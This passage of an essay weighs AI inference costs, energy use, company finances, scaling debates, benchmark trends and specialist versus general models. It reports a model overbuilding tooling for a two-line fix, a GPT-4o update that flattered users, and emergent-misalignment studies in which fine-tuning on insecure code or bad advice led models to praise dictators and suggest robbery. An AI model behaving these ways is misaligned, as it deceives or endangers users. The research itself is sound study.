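Some of the extra work is pointless. Raffel retells Willison's story of asking Anthropic's Fable to fix a simple visual bug. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, and the fix was two lines long. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with the right tools would have done better. Even if the price of a token falls to a tenth of what it was, a job that uses thirty times as many tokens costs three times as much.

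### Electricity

Energy figures also support both sides. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds, and that this had fallen 33-fold in a year. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so an hour of thought uses about as much energy as 80 of those requests. But the median request is short. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that a request with 100,000 tokens of input could use about 40 watt-hours, and an agent may make many requests of that size in an afternoon.

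Training takes much more energy. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needed 31 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 22 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A brain uses about 2.3 megawatt-hours in its first 13 years, a ten-thousandth as much. This gap is large, but much smaller than the gap in the number of words each learns from.

People who live near data centres worry about total electricity use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* quotes a higher projection from JP Morgan, in which companies build 122 gigawatts of new capacity between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of $5 to 7 trillion. At full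 capacity, that would use about 1,070 terawatt-hours a year. Total use can rise even if each request takes far less electricity, if people find enough new uses for a cheaper product.

### What small models owe to large ones

In June 2025 Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued that small language models are the future of agents. Most of an agent's calls to its model are for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted tool call, and a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one of 70 to 175 billion. They examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls made to large ones. These estimates are judgements from reading the programs, not measurements, but they are plausible, and notable coming from a company that sells chips for large models.

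Raffel makes a broader case by analogy with aviation. In the 1960s people expected airliners to keep getting faster, and Boeing saw the 747 as secondary to its supersonic project. Sixty years later airliners still look like the 747, because halving the flight time wasn't worth the cost and the noise. He thinks language models may be "good enough" at a size well below the largest, and asks whether someone who wants a taco recipe needs a model that can settle an Erdős conjecture.

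Defenders of large models reply that the small ones learned from them. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a large one, the teacher. When the teacher continues "the cat sat" with the invented probabilities used earlier, 62 per cent for "on" and 15 per cent for "down", the student can learn from the whole list. Ordinary text shows it only the one word that happened to come next. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss at each token is

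$$-\sum_{w} p(w)\,\log q(w)$$

summed over the vocabulary. A simpler method, common for reasoning models, is to train the student on answers the teacher has written out.

DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model in January 2025. One copy went through large-scale reinforcement learning and solved 47 per cent of the problems in a well-known mathematics contest. The other skipped that stage and trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by the much larger R1, and solved 73 per cent. The small model could hold the skill but couldn't learn it efficiently by trial and error. Phi-4 fits the same pattern, because larger models, including GPT-4o, wrote much of its training text. It still beat GPT-4o on science questions, so a model can outperform one that helped train it.

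Whether the teacher's cost should count against the student depends on who is asking. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, separates the cost of building a system from the cost of running it. In simplified form,

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{\text{cost of building}}{\text{number of tasks}} + \text{cost of running}$$

A firm choosing a model to process its invoices can ignore what the large teacher model cost, because someone else has already paid for it. If the firm would spend $90,000 to train and test a small model that cuts the cost of each invoice from 10 cents to 1 cent, it would recover the money after a million invoices. That makes the small model suitable for a large retailer but not for a freelance photographer. A comparison of the two technologies as a whole has to include the teacher's cost. Small models are then a cheap way to deliver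 abilities that, so far, large models have usually had to acquire first.

Emadi also warns that many studies let a model answer a question 100 times and count it as solved if any answer is right. A small model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would score over 99 per cent this way, if its attempts were independent. But a user gets only one answer, so most of that score is of no use to her unless a program can pick out the right one.

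### Who is paying

LeCun told CNBC in June that the cost of running AI services was falling "but not nearly fast enough", and that "the use for most people is funded by the investors" (TechSpot, *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*, 2026). He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise prices, cut costs or face "a big bubble explosion". He also said that running agents at their present level costs far more than users are willing to pay (华尔街见闻, *“AI教父”最新警告*, 2026). The same article reports that Sam Altman had called the cost of AI a huge issue for OpenAI's corporate customers. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) points out that LeCun is selling the alternative.

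OpenAI's accounts fit his description. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to figures repeated by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts that loss at $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter, and notes that it excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation.

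The figures imply that revenue grew by about $3.3 billion while costs grew by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with roughly $1.25 of extra cost. If that continued, the loss per dollar of sales would keep shrinking but never disappear. However, these costs include research and the training of future models, so they don't show that OpenAI loses money on each answer it sells.

Anthropic's finances look very different. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives the main figures from the company's 26 October filing, in billions of dollars.

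| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |

In a year, Anthropic's spending on computing fell from $2.01 per dollar of revenue to 55 cents. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the filing is an accounting charge for the higher value of notes that Anthropic had issued. Operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than in the whole first half. LeCun's statement that all these companies lose money was still barely true of Anthropic under standard accounting in June, and customers were paying for most of what they used.

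On 13 November, the week before Anthropic's shares went on sale, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the AI boom was ending. He has argued since 2023 that every company trains similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead, and competition pushes prices down while training gets more expensive. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, and he discounts Anthropic's one profitable quarter because he thinks Elon Musk's company subsidised it with cheap computing. By then Nvidia's shares had fallen 29 per cent in six months, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had fallen 54 per cent.

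Three days later, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* (2026) that "it pretty much looks like game over for the current AI bubble" and doubted that the sale would go well. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the most any company has raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Marcus had judged the price better than investors' mood. He had guessed that Anthropic would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the offer price valued it at roughly that.

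Share prices are poor evidence about efficiency. Marcus attributes part of the fall to the midterm elections and to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, who had been financing many of his own customers. Marcus's point about competition is better, but it is compatible with models being efficient. If every company can serve a task for a tenth of last year's cost, the savings may go to customers instead of shareholders, as they often have with airlines.

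The comparison between the two companies is also evidence against blaming the technology for the losses. Both run very large LLMs on similar chips, but Anthropic comes close to covering its costs while OpenAI spends about two dollars for each one it earns. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and 80 per cent of its revenue is tied to usage. OpenAI built its business around a consumer chatbot and has only recently begun to earn most of its revenue from businesses. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI began showing advertisements in February and by August expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, which would cover about four days of its costs.

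Anthropic's position depends on demand continuing to grow. Much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment, while its computing contracts can run for years and may require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease costs about $125 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which would be more than a third of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

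## Whether the models themselves are still improving

Commitments on that scale are easier to justify if each new model is clearly better than the last. Newport doubts that this is still true of the core model. Speaking for LeCun, he divides the recent history of LLMs into three stages. From 2020 to 2024, companies made their models larger and trained them for longer, and the improvements were obvious. After GPT-4 the gains "petered out", and he says that OpenAI, xAI and Meta all built bigger models without another big improvement.

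In the second stage, from the summer of 2024, developers turned to post-training, teaching models to reason in writing and training them on particular kinds of question. Scores rose on tests most users had never heard of, but the underlying model seemed much the same. In the third stage, from the autumn of 2025, the gains came from the programs around the model, especially coding agents. A Learning Day's *What if AI doesn’t get much better than this?* (2025) quotes an essay Newport published that August, which compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. By this comparison, GPT-3 was a sedan, GPT-4 was a sports car, and the industry has since been tuning sports cars.

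If he is right, a new model in an old scaffold should do little better than the old model did, and researchers can check that.

### The age of research

Some people who helped start the scaling era now expect less from it. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from November 2025, Sutskever says companies loved scaling because they knew that buying more data and computation would get them a better model, whereas a research project might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects the field to go back to trying many ideas, as it did before 2020, "just with big computers".

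He soon clarified, according to The Decoder, that scaling will keep bringing improvements and progress won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. His view of the approach's limits is close to LeCun's, but he disagrees with the claim that the core model has stopped getting better.

Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, has made a more technical case. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) she answered no. Dubach (2026) summarises her evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM despite having only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to a public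 leaderboard and found a trend of smaller models beating larger ones.

Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, but Llama is so much smaller that its training took only about a fifth of the computation. The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues puts Falcon's loss about 0.19 above the floor and Llama's about 0.26, so Falcon should have been the better model. The formula leaves out the quality of the text and what developers had learned about training in the meantime. Hooker's examples are evidence that the networks themselves were improving, although her title suggests decline, since 8 billion parameters could now do what had recently taken 180 billion.

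Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only loss, so Newport's first stage could have ended even if the scaling law still held. Loss could keep falling as predicted while users stopped noticing the difference, or while the next useful ability required a lower loss than anyone could afford to reach.

### What a larger model still buys

The best public test of a larger pre-training run is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Karpathy estimated that its pre-training used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. By the formula, that should remove roughly 30 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

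| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 54 | 71 | 80 |
| Competition mathematics | 9 | 37 | 87 |
| Short factual questions | 38 | 63 | 15 |

The larger run did work. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at everything in the table, especially at recalling facts, as expected of a network with more room to store them. But a much smaller model beat it on problems that take several steps, and GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within months. The idea that size was the best thing to spend money on probably ended around then.

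ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reached a similar view that August. Developers had by then completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and he saw no very large jump from either. He did find that progress on software tasks was about 50 per cent faster than its historical rate.

The evidence became more mixed at the end of 2025. Sutskever mentioned in the interview that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, had just written that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any his team had seen, and he credited both pre-training and post-training. He was promoting his own product, but he was also in a position to know. The leading companies now rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders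 can't say how much of the progress in 2026 came from larger runs.

Newport's first two stages have also become harder to tell apart. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka describes "mid-training", in which developers continue training a pre-trained model on more specialised text, using the same next-token method. Mid-training therefore uses the method of pre-training for the purpose of post-training.

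### Whether reinforcement learning only tunes

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much post-training can do by itself. The company started with a pre-trained model and applied only reinforcement learning, adding no parameters. The model's average score on a single attempt at a well-known mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

There is a serious argument that reinforcement learning is still tuning. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did much better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts, so in most cases the training had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones. A pre-trained model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256, so in a sense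 it already has the ability. But a user gets only one answer, so training that raises the chance of a correct one from 1 to 70 per cent makes the model much better for her. A team at Nvidia later trained for longer on a wider range of tasks, and its models solved some problems that the original had never solved in any number of attempts. The Tsinghua result may therefore depend on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, since the models tested had received little by the standards of 2026.

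This kind of training is very inefficient. Sutskever points out that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before its solution is graded, and that single grade is then applied to every step. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit of information, even for an attempt of 20,000 tokens, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every token. Sutskever expects developers to make more use of value functions, which give a running estimate of success, like Sutton's V. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. He thinks a value function would save computation, but that a model could learn the same things more slowly without one.

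Some of the improvement also comes from longer answers. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task to get the top score on one widely used index, and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. A critic could fairly say that the score reflects time spent as well as ability, but older models couldn't have used the time. A model that hasn't been trained to write long answers tends to repeat itself or wander. Learning to make good use of another ten thousand tokens changes the weights, so it is an improvement in the model itself.

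### Changing one part at a time

A researcher can separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold by changing each while keeping the other fixed. Few people have published both comparisons for the same task, but published work on software repair comes close.

In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of real bugs from open-source projects. It fixed 11 per cent of them with a plain command line and 18 per cent with an interface designed for a language model, which showed files in manageable pieces and rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the whole gain came from the interface.

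The same group later built a minimal agent, about a hundred lines of code that only let the model run commands, and used it to compare models on a related set of 500 bugs. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o fixed 22 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, fixed 74 per cent. That year includes most of Newport's second stage and the start of his third, when by his account the core hardly changed and the programs around it made the difference. But both models in this comparison used the same minimal program. The fixes for these bugs are public, however, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

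Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggest that the models are still improving, though they show how much a scaffold can add as well. The best models, working with only their own notes, scored below 1 per cent in May and 81 per cent in the autumn. Better handling of memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63 per cent to nearly 100. A good scaffold does little for a weak model, but a strong model can score well below its ability if its scaffold is poor.

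METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried the same approach with people using the models. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was one task in one pilot, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But both models came out in the first half of 2026, well after the fundamental improvements had supposedly ended.

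### The long-run measures

Single tests are a poor record of progress because models soon get nearly everything right on them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. In simplified form, it assumes that a model of capability C will score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

on a test of difficulty D, where α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published results. If a test has a D of 160 and an α of 0.1, for example, a model at 150 should score 27 per cent and a model at 174 should score 80. When one test becomes too easy, harder ones continue the scale.

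Epoch AI set the scale in 2025 by giving GPT-5 a value of 150. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had reached 174, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The previous record, Astra's 169, was about two months old, and at 14 points a year a rise of five points should take more than four months. These scores show that models are still getting better at the tests, but the scale has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether the step from 169 to 174 is larger or smaller in practice than the step from 150 to 155.

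METR uses a unit that is easier to grasp. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The researchers pay professionals to do the tasks, run each model on them six times, and fit a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

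where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't say how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days for the whole record since 2019. The pace has therefore risen during a period when, on Newport's account, the core was hardly improving.

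A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most work. If k is, say, 0.8, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes tasks of nearly five hours 80 per cent of the time, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

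The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without assuming that the human completion times were exact. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, shows the effect of this uncertainty. In January she guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, Cotra (2026) called her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, although the tasks had changed by then.

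The steepest rise was in mathematics. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no other model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

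### Three results from 2026

The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, but nobody knew whether the unit distance conjecture was true until an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid with a spacing of 1 have up to four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so a step of three across and four up also has length 1. Finer grids do better, but the number of pairs then grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements that do, by a margin that grows as a fixed power of n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

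The second result concerns 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem that asks whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The best proven methods took roughly 1.3ⁿ steps, so doubling the number of variables squared the number of steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth, and researchers had based many other results on it. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by one of its models, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input.

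The third is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Alpöge guided the model for months, while most problems in OpenAI's October release took a single prompt. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's model worked beyond the length of its attempts and the form of its proofs.

Critics often say that LLMs can only recombine what is in their training text. In one sense that is true of every mathematician, because a formal proof is a sequence of permitted steps from known statements. The claim is only meaningful if it means that the models can't go far beyond what people have already worked out. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argued in September that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they had first looked. This was reasonable to check, since a model can find a forgotten argument and present it as new. But no forgotten paper contained the refutation of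 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which came a month later. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, as saying that the proof of it, also from October, introduces a completely new construction.

A narrower version of the objection is that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a long search may be enough to produce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found no support for this. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 through 2025.

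So either the recombination claim is wrong for mathematics, or it also describes human mathematicians. The results are also hard to fit into Newport's third stage, because no scaffold available in 2024 could have gotten such proofs out of GPT-4.

### Where nobody can check the answer

A critic's better reply is that all this progress has come on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Raschka wrote at the end of 2025 that developers were applying reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mainly to mathematics and code, and those fields have seen the largest gains. METR (2026) specified such tasks when it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks".

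METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's hand-graded test of office work, described earlier, had similar results.

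But the models are also improving at designing tests. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at this work, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Judgments of a test design depend on who is reading it, so researchers can see progress but can't say how fast it is.

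In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap in figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that if benchmark results carried over to real work, the best models could have had a horizon of 26.7 hours in September at an 80 per cent success rate. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply.

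The ratio depends heavily on his starting figure, which he got by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's units. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for a 50 per cent chance of success. With the illustrative slope used above, that would be nearly five hours at 80 per cent, about 24 times OpenAI's figure. Real requests can also be impossible as stated. If 15 per cent are, a model must complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. These corrections shrink the gap but don't close it. METR gives some of the reasons in describing its method. It says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that models do substantially worse when people grade the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

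Sutskever's theory is that this happens because developers want good scores at launch and so, perhaps without meaning to, build training exercises that resemble the tests. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. He also describes asking a model to fix a bug, watching it introduce a second one, and then getting the first one back when he complains about the second.

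Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in his newsletter, *The Batch*, in late 2025 that developers improve LLMs in a more piecemeal way than most people realise. To make a model better at some kind of work, they often have to find or write suitable data, or build an environment where the model can practise. On his account, much of what looks like a general gain in intelligence comes from thousands of these separate improvements.

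Ng's description of the work is probably right, and it fits what Amodei said about practice environments for Excel and Slack. Ng and Amodei disagree about how much improvement in one field carries over to others. If each improvement stayed within its own field, models would get no better at work nobody had prepared them for. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though from very different starting levels. The better test designs are another sign of some transfer. Neither finding rules out Ng's account, because developers may have been preparing data for those fields too.

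Piecemeal progress still improves the model itself, because all the separate lessons end up in the same weights. But it is expensive, and it depends on what developers choose to work on. An accountant's AI assistant may get much better in a year when a company builds bookkeeping exercises, and otherwise hardly improve.

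## One shared engine or many specialised systems

A company that has written bookkeeping exercises can use them to train the model behind all its products or a separate model that only does bookkeeping. If it trains the shared model, the exercises can also improve or damage its chatbot and coding agent.

### The price of splitting the budget

The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much worse separate models would predict text. Suppose a company uses the computation needed for one model like Chinchilla to train ten models instead. Each model and its training text must then be about 3.2 times smaller. The error from limited network size rises from 0.083 to 0.123 and the error from limited text from 0.163 to 0.225, so each of the ten has about 41 per cent more avoidable error than the single model.

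This probably overstates the loss, because the formula assumes that every model must predict the same broad mix of text. A bookkeeping model doesn't need to learn chess openings. But it also has far less text to learn from, and understanding bookkeeping documents requires a lot of arithmetic, law and ordinary English that isn't explained in them.

A shared model also spreads both improvements and mistakes quickly, since one new set of weights can go into every product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

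### Bloomberg's finance model

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg built a specialised model, BloombergGPT, with 50 billion parameters. It trained the model on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), BloombergGPT significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks while performing competitively on general ones.

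BloombergGPT's lead was short-lived. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT got 43 per cent. BloombergGPT was still slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial documents, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57, but an old statistical method trained only for that task scored 83.

BloombergGPT and GPT-4 differed in budget as much as in strategy. Training BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 50 billion parameters × 569 billion tokens). Outside estimates for GPT-4 are more than a hundred times higher. So the result doesn't show that a general model beats a specialist of equal cost, though few firms outside the AI industry can afford to train one.

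Medicine provides a more recent comparison, in which the specialised tool won. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an analysis limited to OpenEvidence users, the tool scored 34 for accuracy, while the general models scored between −21 and −4. People may favour a tool they already use, but OpenEvidence also led in an analysis of shorter answers, scoring 17 for accuracy while the best general model scored −21.

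OpenEvidence got its highest score, 47, for the quality of its sources. The company has licensed material from leading medical journals, so part of its advantage may come from better sources, which a general model could also search if it had access. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) had found no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in daily practice. The new comparison is evidence for specialised products, but it can't show whether they need specialised weights.

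### Proteins and weather

The case for specialised weights is much clearer in protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. It has fewer than 100 million parameters and was trained mainly on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory.

AlphaFold gets much of its information from related proteins in other species. If two distant parts of the chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. AlphaFold compares many related sequences to find such pairs. Its designers also built in the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. An LLM trained on biology papers learns what biologists wrote about proteins, which seldom includes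 the positions of thousands of atoms.

Weather forecasting is similar. DeepMind's GraphCast, with 37 million parameters, learned from about 40 years of weather records, and in 2023 it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of the measures tested. Both fields have large archives of non-text measurements, fixed types of input and output, and an exact way to score a prediction. Bookkeeping mostly lacks these features, since much of the evidence about a doubtful expense is in emails.

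The essay *Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* treats AlphaFold as evidence that general intelligence will come from a society of specialists. But AlphaFold can't choose which protein is worth studying or explain the answer to a colleague. An LLM can do both and run AlphaFold as a tool. This is compatible with the one-model bet, because the LLM still does the general part of the work.

### When one lesson damages another

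When a model stores everything it learns in the same weights, training for one purpose can weaken something else, a problem called interference. OpenAI reported an example in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 per cent, 80 per cent of them are right. GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

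Training from human feedback hardly changed the model's knowledge. Its average score on a range of exams was 73.7 per cent before and 74.0 per cent after. The training made the assistant more helpful but less accurate at assessing its own answers, and the exam scores alone would not have revealed this decline.

The way developers teach a model a new skill seems to strongly affect whether it keeps its other abilities. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. The model tended to lose ability in other subjects when it learned by imitating written solutions, but mostly kept it when trained with reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already produces, so it changes the weights less.

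Interference may also explain some declines between versions. *LiveClin* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash. But companies change many things between versions, so nobody outside them can say whether training for some other skill caused these declines.

### Bad code and bad character

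In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked it about other things. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

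Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used nearly identical insecure code but had the user request it for a security course. The bad behaviour largely disappeared, so the model must have been responding to what the examples implied about the assistant, which in the original experiment was secretly harming its user.

OpenAI researchers then showed that the effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model gave a user who needed money quickly suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded bad advice, even though a grade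 carries far less information than a written example.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and after this training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the damaged versions behave better. A plausible explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, including villains. Training on harmful answers then strengthens a character who would give them, and that character would also behave badly on subjects other than cars.

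Nadaf tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful training, he found much the same difference in the model's activity between a reckless speaker and a careful one across four unrelated topics. Blocking this difference throughout the harmful training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the untouched model raised the rate to as high as 45.4 per cent. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

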